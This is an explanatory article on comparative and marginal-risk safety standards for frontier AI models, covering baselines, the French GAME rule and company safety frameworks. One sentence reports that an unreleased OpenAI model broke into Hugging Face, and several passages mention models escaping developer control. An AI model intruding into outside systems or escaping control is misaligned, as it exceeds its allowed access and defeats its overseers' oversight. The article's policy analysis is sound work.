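# Comparative and incremental safety standards for AI models

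## What a comparative safety standard asks for

Under a comparative safety standard, a new product passes if it adds little or no risk beyond a reference that people have already accepted. An absolute standard instead limits the product's total risk, whatever else is in use. Regulators of railways, aircraft and nuclear plants have used such standards for decades. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that frontier AI companies increasingly use comparative standards to assess their own models.

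A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such a model might cause great harm by helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or escaping its developer's control. A capability evaluation tests whether a model has the skills to do these things, for example by asking it questions about virology or having it try to break into a simulated network. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.

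Developers can bring all this together in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case otherwise. The paper calls the definition of "safe enough" the objective. In its worked sketch, the objective is absolute: the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The paper says an objective can also be comparative. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, often commit to showing that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

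A safety case can also use comparison to argue that an objective has been met. Buhl and colleagues list this approach alongside direct risk estimates and adherence to guidelines. A developer might keep the absolute objective of one in ten million and argue that the new model meets it because the old model did and the new one is no more dangerous, an inference that can be checked with simple algebra.

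### The two standards as formulas

Let R stand for a risk over a fixed period, say the probability that a model causes a catastrophe of a given size within a year. An absolute standard then has the form

R(new) ≤ T

where T is the stated limit. A comparative standard has the form

R(new) − R(reference) ≤ δ

The left-hand side is the marginal risk, and δ is the largest increase that the rule allows (in medical statistics, the non-inferiority margin). With δ = 0 the new model may be no worse at all. The same idea can also take the form of a ratio:

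R(new) / R(reference) ≤ 1 + ε

The ratio rule allows a larger increase in risk when the reference is riskier, while a fixed δ allows the same increase whatever the reference's risk. With ε = 10%, the ratio rule allows an extra risk of one in ten million if the reference's risk is one in a million. If the reference's risk is one in a hundred, it allows an extra one in a thousand, which is ten thousand times as much.

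Moving R(reference) to the other side gives R(new) ≤ R(reference) + δ, so the riskiest model that can pass the difference test has a risk of exactly R(reference) + δ. Passing the comparison therefore guarantees that a model meets the absolute limit only if

R(reference) + δ ≤ T

Suppose the limit T is 10 in a million and the allowed increase over the reference, δ, is 1 in a million. If the reference is at 8, a new model passes the comparison only at 9 or below, so any model that passes is also under the limit. If the reference is at 12, a new model at 13 passes the comparison but exceeds the limit by 3. The comparison can also be stricter than the limit. If the reference is at 2, a new model at 7 fails the comparison even though it is well under the limit.

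Checking the condition R(reference) + δ ≤ T still requires an absolute estimate of R(reference). Someone must have made that estimate at some point, or found another reason to think the reference is safe enough.

### Why absolute risk is hard to estimate

Older industries do publish absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson et al., 2010) describes how German railway engineers derive their limit from natural mortality. In well-developed countries, children between 5 and 15 have the lowest mortality of any age group, and natural causes kill about 2 in 10,000 of them per year. The engineers assume that a person is exposed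 to 20 technical systems at once and allow each system 5% of that rate, which gives the railway a limit of one death per 100,000 people per year.

Stating a limit is much easier than showing that a system meets it. Even for nuclear plants, which have decades of operating data, Knochenhauer and colleagues report that the risk models contain so many uncertainties that compliance is hard to demonstrate, and that regulators usually avoid applying the numerical limits strictly. The calculated risk also tends to rise as analysts widen the scope of their models and revise their data, so a plant can look worse in a later assessment even if it hasn't changed.

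There is far less evidence for estimating the risks of frontier AI. Williams and colleagues give three reasons why a model's absolute risk is hard to measure: catastrophes are rare, they depend heavily on context, and there is little empirical evidence about them. Direct observation would take too long to provide the missing evidence. If a system runs for n years without an accident, the usual 95% upper bound on its yearly accident rate is about 3/n. A developer would therefore have to observe a model for about 30 million years without an accident to confirm the limit of one in ten million.

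The remaining evidence is indirect, mainly capability evaluations and expert judgement. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in prompt wording can change evaluation results, and that testers may give a model less computing power or poorer tools than later users will. A good result on a virology test does not establish the probability of mass death, which also depends on how many people want to do harm and what other obstacles they face. For this reason, most companies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards, and do not state the probability of harm.

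*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on AI safety cases, raises a more awkward difficulty. Risk assessors normally combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is the end of humanity, the severity looks infinite, and any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk. Such a model would exceed any finite threshold T. One way around this is the British legal principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, under which an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Another is to use a comparative standard.

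Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk often the appropriate measure because it captures how much a decision about release changes the world. If most of the danger would exist anyway, knowing the total danger does not help a developer much in deciding whether to release.

### How a shared error cancels

The technical case for comparison is that assessors who use the same methods on two models will often make the same mistake twice. Suppose that they overlook a route to harm that both models open up equally, worth 3 in 10,000 per year:

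| Risk per 10,000 per year | Reference model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Overlooked by the assessors | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Estimated risk | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both estimates are badly wrong, but the estimated difference is exactly right because the error cancels in the subtraction. Under a comparative rule with δ = 2, the assessors correctly pass the new model. Under an absolute rule with T = 3, they also pass it, but wrongly, since its true risk is 5. The true risk is the same whichever rule they use, so the overlooked danger remains even when the comparative verdict is correct.

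Many errors in risk estimates are multiplicative, rather than additive like this one. Analysts usually calculate risk as a product. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), for example, multiplies how often a traffic situation arises by the probability and severity of a crash, then sums the results over all situations. For AI misuse, one factor would be the number of people who try. If assessors guess that number ten times too low, true risks of 10 and 12 become estimates of 1 and 1.2. The ratio is still 1.2, so the ratio form gives the right answer. But the difference shrinks from 2 to 0.2, so with δ = 1 the difference form passes a model that should fail. A rule-maker who expects errors of this sort has a good reason to prefer the ratio, even though it is more lenient when the reference is risky.

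If the random errors in the two estimates have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ (how closely they vary together), the variance of the difference between the estimates is 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ², the variance of a single estimate, only when ρ exceeds one half. If the errors are unrelated, the comparison is noisier than either absolute estimate.

The comparison therefore depends on how similar the two models and their circumstances are. The most obvious possible difference is scale. Williams and colleagues note that harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of people exposed. If two models are equally dangerous per user, a per-user test will show no difference between them, but if the new one has ten times as many users, it will do ten times the harm. It also matters whether the new model replaces the old one or runs beside it. Williams and colleagues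 give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event. Running both could double the probability of such an event.

Differences in use also distort the comparison. If testers examine both models as chatbots, and customers then set the new one to work on its own for hours with internet access, the tests miss more of the new model's risk than of the old one's. A new kind of failure distorts the comparison most. Suppose the new model in the table has another route to harm, which the old model lacked and the tests do not cover, and that this adds 6 in 10,000 to its risk. The true difference is then 7 in 10,000, but the estimate is still 1 in 10,000.

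### An early version: the French railway rule

French transport engineers use the principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new guided transport system to be, as a whole, at least as safe as any equivalent existing system. Knochenhauer and colleagues contrast it with the German mortality rule and British ALARP. The legal form is GAME, which replaces *aussi bon* with *équivalent*. *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011), a guide from STRMTG, the state service that oversees ski lifts and guided transport, quotes a 2003 decree that requires a level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of existing systems with comparable services. A 2017 decree adds that engineers must take account of advances in good practice and of operating experience.

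In practice, the French rule is much more demanding than its formula. According to STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the reference system must have been in service for at least two years, with no accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. Matching an unsatisfactory system is not enough for approval. The developer must identify every difference between the old and new systems and still describe the new one in full. For a whole transport system, STRMTG considers a purely numerical proof unsuitable because too many factors interact.

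"Globally" lets engineers offset some weaknesses with strengths elsewhere, but STRMTG limits how far they can do this. Preventing more individual accidents, such as trams hitting pedestrians, cannot make up for a greater risk of derailments or fires. Developers also may not count the lives saved when passengers switch from cars to the new tram. That saving may well be real, but STRMTG reasons that crediting it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems, since almost any tram is safer than road travel.

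An innovation with no reference system to compare it with needs an explicit risk analysis, unless recognised technical standards already cover it. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) extends this logic to driverless road transport, where a specific safety study can replace the missing reference system. The European railway method of 2009 is similar. According to Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter's *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (2016), a railway may follow codes of practice or compare itself with a reference system, and must estimate the risk explicitly if it can do neither. Buhl and colleagues took their three kinds of safety-case argument for AI models from this European scheme.

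### The working parts

The French rule is useful as a pattern because it gives some answer to each question that a comparative standard raises.

| Part | What the rule-maker has to settle | Answer in the French rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the new system is up against | A comparable system with two years of good service |
| Margin | How much worse the new system may be | No worse overall |
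| Test | What evidence counts | A complete list of differences, with an assessment of each |
| Rule for novelty | What to do where the baseline offers no guide | Recognised standards or an explicit risk analysis |
| Consequence | What a successful comparison earns | Relief from repeating earlier safety proofs |
| Control of accumulation | How to stop small increases from adding up | No allowance for increases, and a duty to keep up with good practice |

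Nearly all of these are still open for AI models. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline, and that companies don't agree on which to use. Two years of service is a long time for a frontier model, and its successor often differs from it in the abilities that make the successor worth releasing. Accumulated risk is also a more pressing problem than on the railways. If δ is above zero and each accepted model becomes the reference for the next, ten releases can all pass and together raise the risk by as much as 10δ.

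## Choosing what a new model is compared with

A model's marginal risk can be several times higher against one baseline than against another. Suppose an attacker trying to make a biological weapon succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 1.2% with the models of 2023, 3% with the riskiest model now in use, and 3.3% with a new model that its developer wants to release.

| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Success rate with the new model | Marginal risk |
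|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 3.3% | 2.3 points |
| Technology of 2023 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.1 points |
| Riskiest model in use | 3% | 3.3% | 0.3 points |

A rule that allows an increase of one percentage point would reject the new model if the baseline is no AI or 2023 technology, but accept it if the baseline is the riskiest model in use. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that for many AI risks it was unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own models or only its competitors'.

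### Origins in the debate over open weights

The concept of marginal risk became more widely used in AI policy during a debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor them or take the model back. Some researchers warned that open models could provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the same information was already on the public internet. They argued that the debate should focus on what open models add compared with existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point.

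Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the existing risk without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. Those six studies could still have been right, but on their own they did not show that open models had raised the risk.

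The framework didn't always favour open models. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a specific victim, and many such models ran on an ordinary phone.

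The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the idea in a July 2024 report on open-weight models, but with a narrower definition. It counted a risk as marginal only if open models posed more of it than each of three alternatives: closed models, other technologies and smaller AI models, and open models already in circulation. Little added risk can meet all three conditions. If a closed model would help an attacker just as much, for example, none of the increase counts. NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that most research covers models that developers have already released, so evidence of danger might appear only after release. NTIA (2024) concluded that the government should monitor open models but not mandate restrictions on them.

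### No AI at all

Comparing a new model with a no-AI baseline measures all the risk that AI adds, including what earlier models have already added. If the danger could not exist without AI, as with a model that escapes its developer's control, the baseline risk is zero and the marginal risk equals the total risk.

For misuse, the best data come from experiments in which only one group has AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI on their computers and on the network. The other group had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and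 OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. A trial of this size is far too small to detect a rise like the one from 1% to 1.2% in the invented example. It was also difficult to keep the control group away from AI. Four of its members reported occasionally using AI tools as a study aid, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. As AI spreads into search engines and office software, it will become harder to arrange a control group that does not use it.

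Written tests can give much clearer results than laboratory studies. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. On one test of virology skills, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. So even after a rule-maker chooses a no-AI baseline, the estimated marginal risk depends on whether assessors measure answers or laboratory work. Laboratory work is closer to the actual danger, but the evidence from it is much weaker.

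Developers have little to gain from a no-AI baseline, since it counts the whole increase in risk that AI has already caused against every new model. Once that increase is large, the baseline also no longer helps distinguish safer models from riskier ones. In the example, a new model that gave the attacker a 2.5% chance would fail a one-point limit even though it would be safer than the riskiest model in use.

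### The technology of a fixed year

If the baseline is a fixed year, evaluators don't have to imagine a world without AI. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). That report was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the example, a 2023 baseline is almost as strict as a no-AI baseline, because the models of 2023 added only 0.2 points. Because the baseline is fixed, developers also gain nothing by waiting for a reckless rival to release first.

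Assessors need access to the old technology, or good records of how it performed. Kapoor and colleagues noted that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes earlier results hard to reproduce. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, and the success rate of an attacker using 2023 models rises from 1.2% to 1.6%. If the developer keeps subtracting the old figure, it will wrongly attribute the 0.4-point increase to AI. A rule that names a year should therefore state whether it freezes only the AI models or the risk figure as well.

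The Forum also objected on commercial grounds that a static standard could hold back developers who follow it while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Those developers might not be able to keep following it unless the whole industry, or several governments, adopted it.

### Human performance

When an AI system takes over a job, as a self-driving car does, the natural baseline is the people who do the job now, but their error rate is often unknown. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed a method for this situation in *MARIA*. They noted that the true outcomes may arrive late, cost too much to establish or remain unknowable, especially for long-standing processes that everyone regards as safe.

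One way round this is to compare something other than accuracy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through an example in which pairs of evaluators assess bids for a contract. It compares pairs of one person and one AI system with pairs of two people, over 200 synthetic cases. The mixed pairs were inconsistent less often, by 0.2%, and the paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse and slightly better. That difference is too small to support "slightly better", since one case out of 200 is 0.5%. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of safety, because two evaluators who share a prejudice will agree and both be wrong.

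To assess misuse risk, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used human experts' scores, where available, as a sign of whether OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had reached expert level. The model scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Such scores measure what a model knows, not how much it helps a novice. For hacking, the researchers had no human scores and only expected that a professional could solve most of the tasks.

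A human baseline suits developers whose system replaces a bad human process. It is weakest when the system serves far more people than the old process did, because comparing harm per user misses the extra harm from serving more people.

### The developer's own previous model

A developer usually has better data on its own previous model than on any other model. It has the weights, old test results and records of how customers used the model, and it can run both versions through the same tests. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version, an example cited by Williams and colleagues. Errors are also most likely to cancel between two models from the same developer, at least when their abilities are similar.

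Comparing a new model with its developer's previous one makes the test easier to pass for developers whose previous model was more dangerous. Suppose two companies each want to release a model that gives the attacker a 3.3% chance of success. If the first company's previous model gave a 3% chance and the second's gave 1.2%, the increase is 0.3 percentage points for the first company and 2.1 for the second, even though the second had been taking the smaller risk. A company releasing its first model has no previous model and needs some other baseline.

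Developers can also shrink the increase from each release by releasing more often, while moving at the same pace overall. The post *marginal risk is bs*, from the AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter The Real AI, makes this objection to marginal risk in general. Under the one-point limit, an increase of 1.2 points would fail as one release but could pass as four releases of 0.3 points each.

### The riskiest model already available

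Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues made a version of it that was as dangerous as they could make it and compared that version with models that were already available. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to answer biology questions using a web browser and to solve hacking challenges. They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

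In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, often by a small margin. On tests the researchers ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. They concluded that gpt-oss posed minimal marginal risk over existing open models. They had not given the rival models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated the rivals and overstated the gap, erring on the side of caution. The gap is still hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many more successful attacks would result from a model scoring 5 points higher on a biology test.

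OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both a capability assessment and a comparison with existing open models. OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to the capability question and thought a significant advance unlikely. The capability question matters because a model with High capability could still pass the comparison if other open models had already reached that level.

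This baseline mainly benefits a developer who releases shortly after a riskier rival. Several companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards in that situation.

### The case for a post-AI baseline, and the reply

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) define a "pre-AI" baseline as one without modern AI systems and a "post-AI" baseline as one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They count 2023-level technology as pre-AI. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Amazon's policy, for example, compared a model with publicly available research and "existing tools", which may or may not include other AI models.

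A good argument for the post-AI baseline is that it measures what a developer would change by withholding the model, which the developer should know before giving up a useful product. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, and 33 succeed with the new model. If the developer withholds it and they all use the riskiest existing model instead, 30 succeed, so withholding it prevents 3 successful attacks. Against the no-AI baseline, the figure would be 23, because only 10 attackers would succeed without AI, but 20 of those 23 attacks would happen anyway with the existing model.

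That calculation assumes that every attacker would find the riskiest existing model and switch to it. Williams and colleagues doubt this. Attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, or may struggle to run it, particularly if it is open and they are used to closed models. They may also do more harm with two models together than with either alone. If only half of the 1,000 attackers would have used the existing model and the rest would have used no AI, the baseline is 20 successes, 15 with the model and 5 without. If all 1,000 then use the new model because it is famous and easy to use, the release adds 13 successes, more than four times the original estimate.

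Even if the developer has the right figure for today, the baseline will have moved by the next release. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes marginal assessment, which compares a model with whatever is already possible, from comparison with a static historical standard. It warns that small increases can build up as the baseline moves, which it calls "risk creep", and Alaga and Chen give the same warning. In the example, seven releases that each add 0.3 points would take the attacker from 1.2% to 3.3%. An irresponsible company can also move the baseline for everyone with a single release.

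Comparison with rivals can hide a large risk even if nobody moves the baseline. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made its AI safe. With one developer, the probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. With two it is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.28%. Each of the three can truthfully say that its project adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk from the other two. Together, these contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk, because if any one developer dropped out, the other two would probably still cause the catastrophe.

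The baseline might also include models that competitors have yet to build. Koessler and colleagues noted that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that drive risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. In the example, a developer could publish both the 0.3 points that its release would add and the 2.1 points by which the risk would then have grown since 2023. It can prevent the 0.3-point increase by not releasing its model. Reversing the other 1.8 points would require action by the companies whose models are already in use, or by a government.

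## Company policies that compare a model with competitors' models

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework that sets out their capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. This means a company may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

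This reasoning is rare in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They find a parallel in biosecurity, where people may regard one more laboratory working with a virus as a small added risk if several already do. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, whereas AI companies largely make the comparison themselves.

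### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has "Critical" capability if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

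The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this. OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase, so outsiders have no threshold to check its judgement against.

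OpenAI also considers competitors' models at an earlier stage, when its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards planned for a release are sufficient. The group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this assessment. A competitor's poorly safeguarded model could therefore make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, although the company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

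OpenAI decides whether a model counts as High in biology by measuring its help to novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release therefore cannot change whether a model counts as High, but it can change how OpenAI responds to one that does.

OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and EU law. Its criteria for accepting a risk include the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not what competitors do. Weaker safeguards that pass under the Preparedness Framework might therefore still fail under the newer one.

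*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The announcement came after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after OpenAI concluded that its coming model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, still applied the existing framework and confirmed Astra as the company's first Critical model. The competitor clause also covers Critical models, so the rewrite will determine whether a rival's carelessness can still justify weaker safeguards on them.

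### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the safety protocols depended partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that provision in September 2025, but under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google still considers competitors when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards.

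Google recommends a level of security for model weights at each threshold, but it may accept less if its security at least matches that of other models with similar capabilities. OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to do better than the other developer, whereas Google only has to do as well. Google also doesn't specify which of the other models sets the standard if their security differs. The EU's code of practice appears to permit a similar comparison for security, at least with open models.

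Google is stricter about models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It does not list competitors' models among the considerations for assessing these models' release safeguards, although it still compares them with competitors' models for security. According to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest update improved the framework, but it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

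As of October 2025, Meta's definition of a dangerous model included a comparison with other models. Its framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model was critical only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide an attacker through every step of an attack. If either model were unavailable, the attacker would use the other, so neither meets Meta's definition, even though the attack would be impossible without at least one of them. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

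Under its framework, also as of October 2025, Microsoft considered how much a model adds to available tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon's comparison with "existing tools" may also cover open-weight models.

A comparison at this early stage can have more effect than OpenAI's clause, because if a model never reaches the threshold, the company has no stronger safeguards to relax and so nothing to announce. Williams and colleagues add that Meta also weighs benefits when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Other companies could then cite Meta's model as a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

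### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI itself would help to prevent that catastrophe.

The condition in Version 2, from October 2024, was much easier to meet. It required that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.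 Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to remain safer than the other developer.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Government action had been slow, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

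Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Some of the plans apply whatever competitors do. For example, Anthropic will maintain or improve its current safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. But it does not commit to following the more ambitious recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen.

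Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. That description exaggerates how much the policy changed, because version 2 already let the company lower its safeguards in response to a competitor.

An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research.

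| Situation | Commitment | Delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors who have such models, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

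Under version 2, a careless competitor could lower Anthropic's requirements, whereas here careful competitors raise them. But neither commitment to delay applies in a close race with a careless competitor, and a single careless competitor is enough to rule out the second. Doubt about competitors also keeps the commitments from applying, since the first situation requires "clear evidence" about them and the second requires "strong evidence". Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not commit to doing so.

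Whether a commitment to delay applies therefore depends largely on which models count as highly capable. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that progress would not count as having doubled if its overall pace stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. AI could therefore do a large share of the research, short of replacing all the researchers, without triggering either commitment to delay.

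The new policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to promote regulation.

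The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors to the board, must also approve the report. Even then, Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report on highly capable models leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. Anthropic could therefore report that it had relied on its competitors' carelessness without any independent expert having checked whether they were careless.

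### Three judgements about a competitor

Williams and colleagues break a company's decision to lower its safeguards into three steps. The company must establish that a competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. As of October 2025, no company's framework explained how the company would carry out these steps.

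Companies find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but reported that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies sometimes evaluate each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and such evaluations would help.

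A cautious company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous normally assumes that it is and adds safeguards. If the company makes the same assumption about a competitor's model, it gains a reason to remove those safeguards.

Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and testing a model from the outside may not reveal them all. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues point out that companies appear to lack rigorous methods for measuring even their own safeguards. A company also has a commercial interest in concluding that its competitor's safeguards are worse, which can bias the comparison.

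At the third step, the company must decide which safeguards to reduce and by how much, without an agreed definition of a meaningful increase in risk. If a company has an 80% chance of being right at each of the three steps, and its errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right at all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### When total risk would stay the same

Even if all three judgements are correct, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. As the previous section noted, Williams and colleagues doubt that all attackers would find the riskier model and switch. Those who stay with the company's own model get new help when it weakens its safeguards.

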